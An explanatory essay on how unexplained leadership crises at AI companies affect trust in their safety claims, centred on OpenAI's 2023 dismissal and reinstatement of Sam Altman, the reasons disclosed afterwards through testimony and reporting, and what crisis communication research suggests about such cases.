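# How unexplained leadership crises at AI companies affect trust in their safety claims

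## What is an opaque governance crisis, and whose trust is at stake?

An opaque governance crisis is a sudden, contested decision by the people who run a company, for which they give no reason, a vague reason or conflicting reasons. Boards and managers remove important people fairly often, and most removals cause little dispute because someone explains them or few people mind. In an opaque crisis, the removal surprises staff and the public, and the explanation is too thin to settle the dispute. At most companies, the damage is limited to careers and the share price. At a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence, it can also reduce trust in the company's safety claims, because outsiders can't check many of those claims themselves and have to take the word of the people in charge.

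Two cases come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. Both cases depend on who holds power at OpenAI, which has an unusual governance structure.

### The board, and OpenAI's unusual version of it

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Directors usually appoint a chief executive to run the company day to day. Because the chief executive's authority comes from the board, the board can take it back, even from a founder and even if the staff object. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains that directors owe duties of loyalty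 and care. Courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

Shareholders are the main check on an ordinary company's board, because they elect the directors and can sue them. OpenAI's board in 2023 had no shareholders because it was the board of a charity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them. Nonprofit directors also choose their own successors.

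OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it moved its business into a new for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in control of both. OpenAI (2019) described the new structure as a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

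Two scholars at Harvard, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe how far this tilted power away from the money. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the operating company. OpenAI told investors to think of their stake "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft didn't even have a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. On the morning of November 17, 2023, six people sat on it: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the management scientist Tasha McCauley. Half the board, in other words, worked for the company it supervised. (Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business by appointing and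 replacing the directors of OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission.)

OpenAI had offered this structure as a reason to trust the company. If profit and safety ever conflicted, a few people with no obligation to investors could overrule anyone, including the chief executive. But outsiders can't tell whether such a safeguard has worked or misfired unless they know why the board acted, because in both cases they see a board abruptly dismiss a powerful man. In May 2026, two and a half years after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Fried and Reiter still wrote only that worries about safety were "apparently" part of the directors' motive.

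### What a company says about safety

A safety claim is a company's statement that its systems or practices are safe, or that it has done certain safety work. For example, *Our structure*, OpenAI's public account of its governance, describes the current role of its Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of Foundation directors, as "providing governance over the safety and security practices of all of OpenAI". Anyone can confirm that the committee exists and that its chair is Zico Kolter, who has no vote on the board of the commercial company. It is harder to establish whether the committee governs anything in practice. It has large formal powers, including the power to halt the release of a model. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan to loosen the nonprofit's control, points out that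 the full scope of those powers is apparently set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

A safety commitment is a promise about future conduct. OpenAI's best-known one is in its Charter, the company's statement of principles. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made readopting the Charter a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

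Outsiders have to take both examples largely on trust, for somewhat different reasons. The evidence for the claim exists but is internal, including minutes, test results, and the record of what the committee asked for and got. The commitment offers nothing to inspect yet, and its terms let OpenAI judge whether the rival is value-aligned and whether it is close, when keeping the promise would cost the company a fortune. The rules that gave the 2023 board its power were hardly more visible. The operating company's founding agreement was never public, and outsiders knew only the passages OpenAI chose to show.

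### Trust, and trust that is deserved

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the definition of trust that most organisational research uses. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. The last part makes the definition fit safety claims well, because someone who could watch every test would not need trust.

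It also distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when they lack alternatives or when an outside power will punish cheating. So the fact that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT is weak evidence that they trust OpenAI about safety. To show that predictability isn't trust either, they give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger," which is why nobody brings him bad news.

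What makes someone worth trusting is a separate matter, which they call trustworthiness and divide into ability, benevolence and integrity.

- Ability is skill in a particular domain. A company may be superb at training models and poor at judging how people will misuse them.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is holding to principles that the other person finds acceptable. People judge it by the consistency of past conduct, by credible reports from others and by whether deeds match words.

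Trust can suffer if any one of these seems to be lacking, though people sometimes trust anyway. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties have had enough dealings to judge each other's goodwill. The public never gets much past that stage with a company's board, so I expect doubts about honesty to weigh heavily with it. I am extrapolating, though, because they built their model for one individual trusting another inside an organisation, and they warned that being vague about who trusts whom leads to confusion.

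The warning applies to OpenAI. After November 2023, a person might have trusted Altman more and the board less, or the reverse, or might have concluded that the whole arrangement was unsound. These losses of trust don't all have the same bearing on a safety claim. A reader who thinks the board was clumsy has reason to doubt its ability to handle a dismissal, while one who thinks the chief executive misled the board has reason to doubt the integrity behind the company's public statements.

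Trust can still be misplaced. Mayer and colleagues describe people who trust blindly, in situations that most others would agree don't warrant it, and people who refuse to trust whatever the evidence. Losing trust is therefore not always bad. Suppose a company falsely announces that it tested a model for dangerous abilities. A crisis that makes people doubt the announcement corrects their mistake. But if the company did the tests well, and a badly explained dismissal persuades people that it didn't, the same fall in trust leaves them worse informed and perhaps less willing to heed a true warning from that company later. A poll that records the fall can't distinguish between these two cases.

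An unexplained decision makes the sorting harder, because people are alarmed without knowing what to be alarmed about. In the 1995 model, people who know nothing about a particular party fall back on their general readiness to trust. Here, too, trusting people probably assume there was a good reason and suspicious people assume a bad one, though neither group has learned much from the decision.

### What makes a decision opaque

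A company can say a great deal and still be opaque. *Organizational transparency* (Schnackenberg and Tomlinson, 2016) defines transparency as "the perceived quality of intentionally shared information from a sender", and divides that quality into disclosure, clarity and accuracy. Disclosure is the perception that the sender has released the relevant information in time. Clarity is how well people can understand the information, and accuracy is how far they think it reflects reality. *Organizational responses to transparency determinants* (Král and Schnackenberg, 2024) uses Bernard Madoff's investment firm to show why disclosure alone isn't enough. The firm sent its investors plenty of information, but the information was false.

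Each kind of non-explanation fails mainly on one of these parts. Giving no reason is a failure of disclosure. Giving a vague reason is a failure of clarity. When OpenAI's board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", readers couldn't tell whether this meant a serious deception or a string of small evasions. Giving conflicting reasons is a failure of accuracy, since they can't all be the whole truth and the listener has no way to pick the right one. A vague reason may be perfectly accurate, but it nearly always leaves something out, so it also falls short on disclosure.

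People do seem to tell these qualities apart. *Validation and Extension of a German Scale* translated a questionnaire built on the three parts, added timeliness and relevance, and asked 120 people to match its 20 items to the five definitions. They matched 18 as the researchers expected. The other two were disclosure items, which the raters could not separate from relevance. That seems right to me for corporate statements, where a long text that avoids the one point people care about feels like no disclosure at all.

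The definition includes the word "perceived", so an honest board can still be opaque if nobody can see that it is honest. It also includes "intentionally", so leaks, lawsuits and a former director's interviews may inform the public without making the company more transparent.

The evidence on how much transparency increases trust is mixed. The German study reports that some earlier research found a positive link and some found none, possibly because researchers measured transparency so differently. In *The effects of transparency perceptions on trustworthiness perceptions and trust*, Tomlinson and Schnackenberg (2022) surveyed two samples of employees, one about their direct managers and one about top management. Disclosure, clarity and accuracy each affected perceived ability, benevolence and integrity in different ways. A manager who shares accurate information that nobody can understand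 may still not earn the trust the situation requires. Because the employees were rating their own bosses, the findings apply more safely to OpenAI's staff than to the public.

### Four audiences

An opaque decision hides more from some groups than from others, and the public sees the least. It has press releases, news reports and the products themselves, but a chatbot that behaves well in conversation shows almost nothing about how the company tests for dangerous abilities or who could stop a release.

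Unlike the public, investors and regulators have a right to ask questions. Investors' rights are contractual and mostly about money; Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI but had no view of the nonprofit board's deliberations in 2023. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have broader rights. They could always go to court over a breach of the charity's purposes, and since the 2025 restructuring, senior executives must also be available to meet their offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Not For Private Gain thought this might produce more oversight in practice than the old structure did, even though the nonprofit now controls less.

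Staff who don't work on safety, such as engineers and salespeople, know their managers, hear internal announcements and see what ships. Most don't see the board's discussions or the details of safety testing. They also tend to own a share in the company's future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such people "superstakeholders" and argues that they push AI companies towards profit much as shareholders would. When staff rally behind an executive, they may be acting partly from trust and partly to protect the value of their equity, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart.

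Safety staff, who test the models and study how they might do harm, can judge many safety claims without relying on trust, because they know whether the work took place. But they do have to trust that leaders will act on a bad result, and that they won't lose their jobs for reporting one. They are also among the few people who could give the public a credible independent check on the company's claims, and people judge integrity partly by such checks. When a company dismisses safety researchers without saying why, their remaining colleagues have to work out whether its leaders punish people for reporting bad results.

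## What did OpenAI's board say in November 2023, and what came out later?

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, they gave one reason, in a single sentence. The details came out over the next two and a half years, mostly from people who had since left the company. The dates of these disclosures matter because staff and outsiders could judge OpenAI only on what they knew at the time.

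### Five days in November

The directors fired Altman over a video call at about noon, California time, and published the news within the hour. OpenAI (2023) announced that after "a deliberative review process," the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with it. The directors said this had hindered them in their duties and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

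The board didn't cite safety as a reason either, though a reader could easily have inferred it. In the same announcement, the board restated the company's mission and then wrote that "new leadership is necessary as we move forward". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, noted that she already led the company's safety work, and predicted a "seamless transition". It also said Greg Brockman would step down as chair but remain an employee. Brockman resigned the same day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

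At an all-hands meeting that afternoon, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, denied that the board had staged a hostile takeover. According to The Information, a technology news site, he told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo that Axios obtained. He ruled out malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed the events to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. But Lightcap was not a director, and by Sunday, according to Bloomberg, he was among the executives pressing for a new board.

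That evening the directors replaced Murati, who had been planning to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety and that its reasoning had been completely different. He didn't say what the reasoning was, but he promised an investigation.

On Monday 20 November Sutskever changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2024) reprinted. He also signed the letter in which nearly all the staff threatened to leave, but he still didn't explain why the board had acted. Staff had by then heard two reasons. Sutskever, who had voted as a director, had cited the mission, and an executive who had no vote had cited poor communication.

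The directors were blunter in private. Sutskever later recalled in a sworn deposition that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would betray the mission. He said Helen Toner, an outside director, answered that allowing it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her at the time. Still, Toner was taking OpenAI's public account of its structure literally.

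Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. Nobody explained his return any better than his dismissal. The board had said on Friday that it no longer had confidence in him, and there was no public statement on whether it agreed to reinstate him because it had been mistaken or because it had lost the dispute.

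On 22 November Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board to warn it about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a grade-school pupil. According to Reuters, the directors had acted partly out of fear of a breakthrough. The Verge soon quoted a person familiar with the matter who denied that the board had ever received such a letter. The Reuters story fitted what little the public knew, namely that a board devoted to the safe arrival of AGI had suddenly removed its chief executive. But when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever eventually gave their reasons, they cited concerns about Altman's honesty and management.

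### How the reasons came out

The first substantial new detail came in December 2023, when The Washington Post reported that senior staff had complained to the board of abusive behaviour by Altman, and that the complaints were a major factor in its decision. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation, by the law firm WilmerHale, had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but the company published no report.

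Toner was the first of the departed directors to go into detail, on a podcast released on 28 May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when the board raised a concern, but that all four directors who voted to fire him eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". As examples, she said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" to the board and supplied screenshots. Toner had a personal grievance too. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she said that Altman had then lied to other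 directors to get her off the board.

Her point about safety processes and the statements by Lightcap and Shear that safety was not the cause could both be true, although they seem to conflict. A board might be satisfied with the safety of the products and the company's pace, and still dismiss a chief executive because it couldn't rely on his reports, including those about safety. For anyone deciding whether to believe the company's safety claims, unreliable reports are arguably a more serious problem than unsafe products or excessive speed, because those claims come from the same executives.

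Toner and McCauley made a similar case in The Economist that week, arguing that AI companies cannot be left to govern themselves and that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They wrote that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers rejected the claims in the same magazine a few days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and added that they had found Altman forthcoming. By June 2024, two former directors had publicly contradicted two current ones, and the public still had no document to check either account against.

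Evidence from inside the company started to appear on 28 March 2025, when The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarised her account of a board that came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Hagey reported two incidents involving safety. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Later he told Murati that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from the safety board's review, but the company's top lawyer denied saying this. Two months after the excerpt, The Atlantic described a breach of the safety board's protocols that Altman had not been forthcoming about. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic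 OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes the article, Sutskever had also told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Chelsea_Sun (2025) described his testimony in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, published on the news site TMTPost on 2 November. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo in 2023 for the three outside directors, at the request of one or all of them. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. At the time, he believed the board should dismiss Altman.

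The deposition also showed that some of the evidence was thin. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had accepted her account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode without speaking to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also hadn't checked a claim that Altman's previous employer, the startup incubator Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view of the episode.

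In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who described about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board. The compilers accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to senior managers and directors, particularly about safety. The reporters also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years earlier and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their summary of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes are useful evidence that a senior colleague doubted Altman well before the 2023 dispute, but Amodei and Sutskever both went on to run companies that compete with OpenAI.

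### The 2026 trial

Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He later started a competitor, xAI. In the lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business. Altman's 2023 dismissal was not part of his legal claims, but his lawyers repeatedly used it to attack Altman's honesty. At the trial in Oakland, California, jurors heard former insiders' accounts of the dismissal, and Altman had to answer them under oath.

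Toner's recorded testimony, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026, came closest to an official statement of the board's reasons. The directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", she said, "so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. This is very close to the wording of the original announcement, so the reason published on 17 November 2023 appears to have been accurate but incomplete.

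McCauley's recording followed on 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described three "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and alarm among OpenAI's senior leaders. Directors were also hearing that others in the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. McCauley tied these concerns to the nonprofit's purpose. She had joined in 2018 because she thought the organisation could withstand investor pressure, but that depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

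Some of the testimony repeated under oath what was already public, occasionally with support from a second witness. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time of the launch, recalled the board voicing "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

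Murati had less obvious reason to help Musk, although she too now runs an AI company. She testified that her concern was Altman saying one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and she replied "no". Sutskever had known of this incident only through her. Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) adds that Murati had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that in November 2023 she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

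The table gives the date each main reason first became public. The first reason is in the board's own words, and the rest are allegations. Altman denies trying to deceive the board.

| Reason | First made public | Full months after the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board | 17 November 2023, in the announcement | 0 |
| Senior staff had complained of abusive behaviour | December 2023, in The Washington Post | Less than 1 |
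| He kept the board in the dark about ChatGPT's launch and his startup fund, and misinformed it about safety processes | 28 May 2024, by Toner | 6 |
| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had excused a model from safety review | 28 March 2025, by Hagey | 16 |
| Sutskever's memo accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" | By 2 November 2025, in Sutskever's deposition | 23 |

Altman testified in the OpenAI trial on 12 May. He denied that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings and had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it. He said the dismissal had felt like "an incredible betrayal" and that he had agreed to return only if the old directors left. Asked whether he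 always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the case against Altman "character assassination".

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had publicly criticised some of the company's legal tactics, but when Sutskever's deposition came out he defended Altman as "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, a commentary on the deposition, and disagrees. He thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying, even by the standards of chief executives, but concludes that the attempt to remove him was mostly about ordinary business matters and was not motivated by AI safety.

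The trial did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman or whether he misled them, and no other court has ruled on either question. On 18 May the nine advisory jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), and Musk announced that he would appeal. A verdict on the allegations would have concerned OpenAI's conversion into a business, not Altman's dismissal.

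### Why the directors kept quiet

The directors' secrecy before the dismissal is the easier part to explain. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but he considered it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. That balance changed when three directors left during 2023. He then sent his memo only to the outside directors, in a self-deleting email, because he worried about leaks. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has given much the same reason for telling almost nobody in advance.

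None of this explains the board's silence after 17 November, when Altman already knew. Hagey's explanation is that the directors felt they couldn't reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, because they were counting on her, as interim chief executive, to calm the staff. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not back Altman, which would have made it harder to name any source. If Hagey is right, Murati was asking the board to justify a decision that rested largely on material she had supplied.

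Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement, though perhaps the directors spent weeks deciding whether to act and very little time on what to say afterwards.

The complaint was also hard to turn into a public statement, because Sutskever had, by his own description, assembled his memo "from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Any one of them could look trivial by itself, and Altman could have offered an innocent explanation for it, as Toner says he had done for years. Some of the evidence was also second-hand. If the directors had published the GPT-4 Turbo story that weekend, they would have been accusing Altman of lying about safety on a colleague's word, without having established whether the model had skipped the review.

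Mowshowitz thinks the dismissal failed because the directors refused to explain it, and that it would have succeeded if they had been open about their reasons from the start and otherwise handled it well. He may be right about many of the staff, who could not have known what was in the memo. His explanation fits Murati less well, because she knew much of the evidence at first hand and still wanted Altman to stay. She testified that she had feared "the company completely blowing up".

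## What does crisis communication research say about such a crisis?

Researchers have spent decades testing how companies should explain bad news, and their work bears on Mowshowitz's claim that the directors would have won if they had explained themselves. The dominant theory is situational crisis communication theory (SCCT), which the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs set out in detail in 2007. Its main idea is that a company's response to a crisis should depend on how much people blame the company for it. The evidence comes mostly from experiments about accidents, pollution and dangerous products, so applying the theory to OpenAI is an extrapolation.

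### How SCCT works

Coombs, in *Crisis Communication as Course Correction*, defines a crisis as a violation of stakeholders' expectations that can harm them or the organisation. Stakeholders are people who can affect an organisation or be affected by it, such as staff, customers and investors. Because a crisis depends on their expectations, managers can't end it by denying that it exists.

SCCT takes its account of blame from psychology. After a bad event, people look for a cause and decide whether it lies with the organisation or outside it. The more responsibility they attribute to the organisation, the worse they think of it. Managers can't read minds, but they can estimate this attributed responsibility from the type of crisis:

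- In the victim cluster, something from outside hurts the organisation too, such as a natural disaster or someone tampering with its product. People attribute almost no responsibility to it.
- In the accidental cluster, technology fails and causes an accident or a harmful product. People blame the organisation a little.
- In the preventable cluster, the organisation could have avoided the harm. Human error belongs here, as do data breaches and misconduct by managers who know they are doing wrong. People blame the organisation heavily.

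People hold a company more responsible for a crisis if it has had earlier crises, which Coombs calls crisis history, or already had a bad reputation. Such a company may have to respond to a minor accident as if it were seriously at fault.

Before managers try to protect the company's reputation, they should give people two kinds of information. Instructing information is guidance on avoiding physical harm, such as a warning not to use a recalled product. Adjusting information helps people cope psychologically, and includes sympathy, an account of what happened and the steps the company is taking to prevent a repeat.

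After that, managers can choose from four groups of responses. They can deny responsibility, which includes blaming a scapegoat or attacking the accuser. They can diminish the crisis by making excuses or arguing that the damage is small. They can rebuild the company's reputation by apologising or compensating victims, or bolster it by reminding people of the company's good works, though Coombs says bolstering adds little to the other responses.

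When people attribute low or moderate responsibility to the company, the two kinds of information are enough. When they attribute high responsibility to it, managers should add an apology, compensation or both. In *State of Crisis Communication*, Coombs reserves denial for rumours and misinformation. He advises against it when the company's fault is unclear, because the damage will be worse if the company later turns out to bear even a little responsibility.

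The advice to apologise doesn't hold when misconduct causes strong moral outrage. Experiments find that apologies and compensation don't improve reputation in such cases. Coombs recommends that the organisation admit the moral violation and say what it is doing to behave better. An accusation that a chief executive lied to his board could easily cause such outrage.

### What the experiments found

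*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. Attributed responsibility and reputation had an average correlation of −0.54, so people who blamed an organisation more tended to think considerably worse of it. Choosing the response recommended by situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) had a correlation with reputation of only 0.23. Squaring these figures suggests that blame accounts for roughly 29% of the variation in reputation and the choice of response for roughly 5%. People's beliefs about what happened seem to matter much more than whether the company chooses the recommended type of response.

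Even the 0.23 may be too high. *Measuring a World in Crisis*, a doctoral dissertation by Page (2018), notes that the recommended responses improved reputation only in student samples. Page then ran a larger test with 1,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read about a potentially deadly building fire. Page varied whether the crisis was a rumour or a misdeed, how offensive it was, which information the organisation gave, and whether the organisation denied responsibility or tried to make amends. Matching the response to the crisis explained about 0.5% of the variation in reputation.

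Participants' ratings of the organisation's messages were a far better predictor, but people who already thought well of the organisation may have rated its messages more favourably. Coombs responded to Ma and Zhan in *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, treating their results as a guide to the theory's limits. According to Page, he conceded that such messages would never have a large effect.

The theory has more support when researchers measure something closer to trust. Many of them use a scale developed by Coombs and Sherry Holladay, with items such as whether the company is "basically honest". The average correlation for recommended responses was 0.31 on that scale and 0.14 on general measures of attitude, where the confidence interval included zero.

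The advice to inform people first has some direct support. Page describes a study in which Kim and Sung gave 242 undergraduates a story about an invented food company whose product had become deadly through tampering or unsanitary conditions. Whether the company gave protective and supportive information affected its reputation more than any other factor in the study, and there was little support for matching the response to the type of crisis. In another experiment, Park told 301 members of an online consumer panel about an invented clothing company that had contaminated a nearby water source. Participants trusted the company more when it gave this kind of information than when it only recalled its good works or did not respond.

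In a 2004 study by Coombs, people also held a company more responsible for a crisis and rated its reputation lower when they learned that it had been through crises before, even if the company was the victim. Coombs presented each of 321 students and community members with one of four crises. He told some that the company had a history of crises, some that it had none, and others nothing about its past.

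A bad prior reputation also makes people blame a company more, but a good one doesn't protect it nearly as reliably. Coombs and Holladay (2006) tested this with 150 students who already liked Disney or Walmart, and found a protective "halo" only for companies with very favourable reputations. Other studies disagree about whether a good reputation helps. In *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2016) explain that a high reputation earns goodwill but also attracts attention and raises expectations. They argue that its effect depends on how strongly people identify with the organisation.

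Coombs considers "stealing thunder" one of the field's most consistent findings. The phrase comes from law, where a weakness in a case does less damage if a lawyer raises it before the opponent does. Similarly, a crisis damages a company's reputation less when the company discloses it before the press does. Beldad, van Laar and Hegner (*Should the shady steal thunder?*, 2018) tested this on 273 Dutch participants, varying who disclosed the crisis first, the company's earlier reputation, and whether the harm was a dangerous product or a moral offence. Coombs cites their work as evidence that even companies with very bad reputations seem to benefit.

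But in *Weathering the crisis*, Lee (2016) found that the technique worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. An AI company might gain less from it, because many people read such companies' announcements as public relations.

### Which kind of crisis was November 2023?

Participants in most of these experiments learn what kind of crisis they are reading about, but OpenAI's announcement of 17 November 2023 did not specify the kind of crisis. The phrase "not consistently candid" fit several explanations, and situational crisis communication theory (SCCT) would recommend a different response to each.

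| What a reader could believe | Nearest cluster | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Altman deceived the board | Preventable: misconduct by the chief executive | Admit the violation and say what will change |
| The board dismissed him without good cause | Preventable: misconduct or error by the directors | Apologise and make amends |
| Altman and the directors misunderstood each other | None fits well; accidental is closest | Explain what happened and how to avoid a repeat |
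| False rumours made an ordinary dispute look like a safety emergency | Victim | Deny the rumours, with evidence |

People voiced versions of all four within a week or so. The first two stories are in the same cluster but call for incompatible statements, because apologising for dismissing Altman would have meant withdrawing the accusation against him. The board could at least have argued for the first story if it had published its evidence, but it did not, so staff and outsiders decided for themselves which story to believe.

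Many people explained the crisis in terms of safety. Fortune (2023) reported a leading theory that the directors feared Altman was commercialising the technology before proper safeguards were in place. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, some employees drew a similar conclusion from Sutskever's remark about making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

*Botched Comms About Altman's Departure from OpenAI* (Newman, 2023), a post by a writer on business communication, shows how even a careful reader can fill an information vacuum, the gap between what people want to know and what anyone has told them, and credit the board with the answer. Newman noticed that "candid" can mean either forthcoming or truthful, an important distinction here. But Newman also wrote that the board's initial statement cited "safety concerns tied to rapid expansion of commercial offerings", a phrase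 that does not appear in the board's announcement.

SCCT also assumes that a single organisation is responding to people outside it. In November 2023, however, OpenAI's board and its management behaved more like rival organisations addressing the same staff. In his memo, Lightcap denied malfeasance and blamed poor communication, which in Coombs's terms is part denial and part diminishing. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) noted that the board had been silent since midday on Friday, so management was interpreting a decision it had not made.

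The memo also carried the risk that Coombs associates with denial. Anyone who believed Toner's 2024 account had reason to think the memo ruled out safety as a cause too confidently.

The directors accused Altman on Friday, and by Monday employees were accusing the directors. Marketing-Interactive's *Why OpenAI's comms strategy was a tragic fail* recounts that employees complained in a letter that the board had not given enough evidence for its charge, and called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". After that, any evidence the directors gave against Altman would also have defended their own jobs, giving listeners a reason to discount it. Lee's finding about persuasive intent suggests that the directors would have been more believable on Friday, before anyone was calling for them to resign.

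It was also unclear who could speak for the company. *Crisis leadership*, a study of more than 30 crises, concludes that the chief executive should speak publicly when people question the organisation's integrity or when earlier statements need revising. OpenAI had just dismissed the chief executive whose integrity was in question, and both Murati and Brockman had sided with him. Sutskever's post was the closest thing to a public apology. Coombs defines an apology as a statement that accepts responsibility, and Newman observes in *New Baffling Comms About OpenAI Leadership Shuffles* that Sutskever didn't quite do so, since he regretted only his "participation" and stressed his good intentions.

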